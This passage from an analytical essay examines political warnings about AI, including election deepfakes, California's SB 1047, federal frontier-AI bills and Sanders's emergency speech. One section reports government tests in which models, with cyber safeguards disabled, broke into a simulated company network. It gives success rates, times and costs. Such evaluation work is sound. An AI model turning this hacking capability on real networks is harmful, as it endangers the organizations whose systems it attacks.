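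In Britain, the narrower focus may have helped the testing survive. A minister who wanted growth from AI could more easily defend an institute that looked for ways criminals might use AI than one that seemed to disapprove of the technology.

### The 2024 election warnings

Politicians who warned about AI in the 2024 elections had a recent example of its misuse. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month James Cleverly, Britain's home secretary, warned that people working for states such as Russia and Iran could use deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) to influence Britain's coming general election.

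US authorities acted quickly. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February that the existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million. By the November election, about 20 states had laws on deepfakes in campaigns. Some of these laws restricted political speech, and in October a federal judge blocked most of one California law as a probable violation of the right to free speech.

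Researchers found fewer deceptive deepfakes than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI deception during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections. It found no clear evidence that any of them changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

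The new laws probably don't explain why so little happened. Britain and about 30 US states had not passed laws on election deepfakes, yet researchers found no sign that deepfakes changed a result there either. But voters everywhere had heard the warnings, and the large technology companies had adopted rules, so comparing places with and without laws can't rule out that the warnings or the companies' rules helped. Researchers could also have missed small effects, because they can't see private messages or know how someone would otherwise have voted.

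Cleverly's warning passes the evidence test because he said only that hostile states could use deepfakes, and someone had just used one. Predictions that deepfakes would decide elections went beyond the evidence. The alarm may also have made it easier to dismiss real images. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was an AI fake, which would have made little sense to people who had never heard of deepfakes.

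### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 was the most prominent early attempt in the United States to turn warnings about catastrophic AI into binding law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

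The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model for risky purposes.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Anthropic offered only qualified support after lawmakers had amended it. Industry opposition is at least as good an explanation for the veto as the one given by some critics of alarm, who treat the veto as proof that talk of catastrophe fails in practice.

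After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, counts three state laws on frontier developers.

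The failed bill may have helped its successor by making the arguments familiar and leading Newsom to seek advice. But the sequence of events also fits the possibility that a more modest bill would have given California a law a year earlier.

### Washington in 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order under which companies could voluntarily share new models with the government. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The administration still preferred voluntary arrangements to new laws, but the export controls showed that it would use existing laws when alarmed.

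On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something more permanent in a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, it would have given the government's testing center a basis in law and a director appointed by the commerce secretary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

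In July the two introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require large developers to publish reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wanted competing private verifiers to check companies, rather than have lawmakers try to write perfect rules.

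By September, after the Hugging Face breach, fear of AI was bringing some Republicans and Democrats in Congress together. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

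The proposals did become stricter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that members of Congress had put forward by early December:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
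| The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models cause to outsiders |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. Unlike the June draft, they would not override stronger state laws. Warnings may have moved lawmakers in this direction, but real incidents, polls and the November elections may have too.

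### Sanders's emergency

Sanders went further than any of these proposals. In his 2 December speech, he called AI a product that experts say "could potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He accused Congress of allowing it "without even the most basic safeguards". The accusation is roughly true of federal law, but he left out the states' rules and the companies' own precautions.

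*Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists the people whose warnings Sanders planned to cite, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, company leaders such as Amodei and Musk, and more than 1,000 scientists. The list is good evidence that his fear is not fringe, but weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because many of the people on it rely on the same arguments and someone can sign a warning while thinking the risk is small.

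Sanders also claimed support from voters. Giella reported that they had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November, which he called "an unmistakable message". But people may oppose a data center over noise or electricity bills. A Politico poll that Giella cites is more relevant. About two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though this does not show that they want a ban.

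No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, Gioino reported. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He will probably be able to hold hearings as a committee chairman. But Trump can veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

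In securitization theory's terms, the speech was an attempt that its main audience had not accepted. It could still affect what politicians talk about. Sanders's 2010 speech against a tax deal, which lasted more than eight and a half hours, made him a national figure even though the deal became law a week later. Curi sees the new speech as a plan for the 2028 presidential campaign, and a researcher who looked only for laws would miss that kind of influence.

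### Which warnings came true

The table compares ten prominent claims with what followed. A claim's accuracy does not determine whether it leads to any action or whether the resulting policy succeeds.

| Claim | Speaker | Date | Action sought | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could make biological weapons easier to build | Sunak | October 2023 | Government testing of models | Institute created; claim unresolved |
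| Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm | Governments at Bletchley Park | November 2023 | International cooperation | More institutes and summits; claim unresolved |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Britain's NCSC | January 2024 | Stronger defenses | AI hacking ability confirmed in tests; total effect on attacks unclear |
| Hostile states could use deepfakes to influence an election | Cleverly | February 2024 | Action with technology companies | Some deepfakes; no evidence of a changed result |
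| Large models could help cause mass casualties | Wiener | 2024 | SB 1047 | Vetoed; narrower law in 2025; claim unresolved |
| The US must win a race for AI dominance | Trump administration | July 2025 | Fewer rules, more data centers | Few federal rules; claim about dominance untested |
| AI could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs | Sanders's office | October 2025 | Protection for workers, including a shorter week | No such federal law; no job losses on that scale |
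| Fable 5 threatened national security | Commerce Department | June 2026 | Restrictions on foreign access | Lifted after 18 days; evidence still secret |
| AI endangers humanity's survival | Sanders | December 2026 | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | No vote; claim unresolved |
| Rapid AI progress requires faster changes to encryption | NSA | December 2026 | Replacement of older methods | Work under way; evidence still secret |

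The warnings about hacking have the best record. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into the test's target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, though its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

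AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not simply ask for the same attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the company's "hard" hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in its top category. Claiming that AI can now break into anything would still be an exaggeration.

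If anything, the institute had underestimated the danger. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, but by February it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the second almost six times. An agency trying to frighten people into funding it would be unlikely to have started with the slower rate.

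The evidence on biology is less alarming but also less conclusive. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory using the internet, with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

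This counts against claims that mid-2025 models could enable almost anyone to make a weapon. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, and models have improved much since. Whether AI could make such weapons easier to build, as Sunak claimed, therefore remains an open question.

### Did people exaggerate what AI would be able to do?

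Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that AI had progressed faster than most groups predicted. This is evidence against the idea that politicians' warnings rested on inflated forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took between six and 18.

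Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

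Todd has long argued that powerful AI may be near, so he had a stake in this result, though he also marked his own forecasts as too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more mixed picture of an earlier period. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most tests. On an advanced mathematics test, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The one clear miss was on a hacking test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

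These results weaken the general complaint that warnings about AI depend on exaggerated abilities, but they don't show that AI will do as much harm as politicians say. Todd notes that, as most forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. People who warned about elections were right that AI could make convincing fakes, but some were wrong about how much the fakes would influence voters. Warnings about jobs or extinction also need separate evidence that AI's abilities will lead to the predicted harm.

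### The argument over backlash

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues feared that alarm would lead to rules against useful inventions. They pointed to extreme proposals, such as one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. No US government has come close to adopting that proposal. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models, and California's law mostly requires disclosure. Mueller's observation that attempts to frighten the public can fail fits this record better than the fear of a rush into restrictive rules does.

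But the order against Anthropic's models gives the critics one strong example of overreach. The company's own warnings had made the order easier to defend. Rejecting new AI laws did not prevent it, because officials relied on an old law. A new law that set out when the government may block a model, and who must review the decision, might have limited officials' power as well as extended it.

Another complaint is that alarm about AI helps large companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Vance made this argument in Paris, saying that officials should be suspicious when big companies ask for safety regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, but several of the largest companies fought SB 1047, which exempted developers of cheaper models.

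Hype about AI's benefits can also serve large companies. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, noted that Google began its 2025 advice to the White House with AI's potential to transform healthcare and ended by asking the federal government to override state AI laws. The institute did not deny that AI could help cancer research, but it objected that this does not require letting the largest companies grow without restraint. Someone who discounts a company's warnings because it profits from them should discount its promises for the same reason.

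AISI is the best example for defenders of early warning. When models became able to break into protected networks, Britain already had people who could measure this, and the NCSC could check the design of their test. A government that had waited for proof would have had to hire staff and build a test network after the danger arrived. Britain might have developed such tests anyway, because it already had a capable cybersecurity agency. But the institute had been working with frontier models for three years, and the weaker US institute shows that governments don't automatically keep this ability.

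The British case supports early warning more than exaggeration. Sunak called the worst outcomes unlikely and told people not to lose sleep, and he still got his institute. A politician who wants to fund testing doesn't have to persuade people that disaster is probable, since testing is useful even when the danger is uncertain. A ban is much harder to justify that way because it does more harm if the fear is wrong.

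In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations change more slowly than models, and that this will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

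The three therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Replacing weak encryption and repairing old software, for example, would help against human hackers even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Politicians could support such work without settling who is right about extinction. It would not satisfy Sanders, because better-protected networks might not stop a superintelligent system that escaped human control. The slow change that Kapoor and his co-authors describe also applies to defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours to break into a network that specialists had spent five months securing, and many organizations will take years to replace their encryption.
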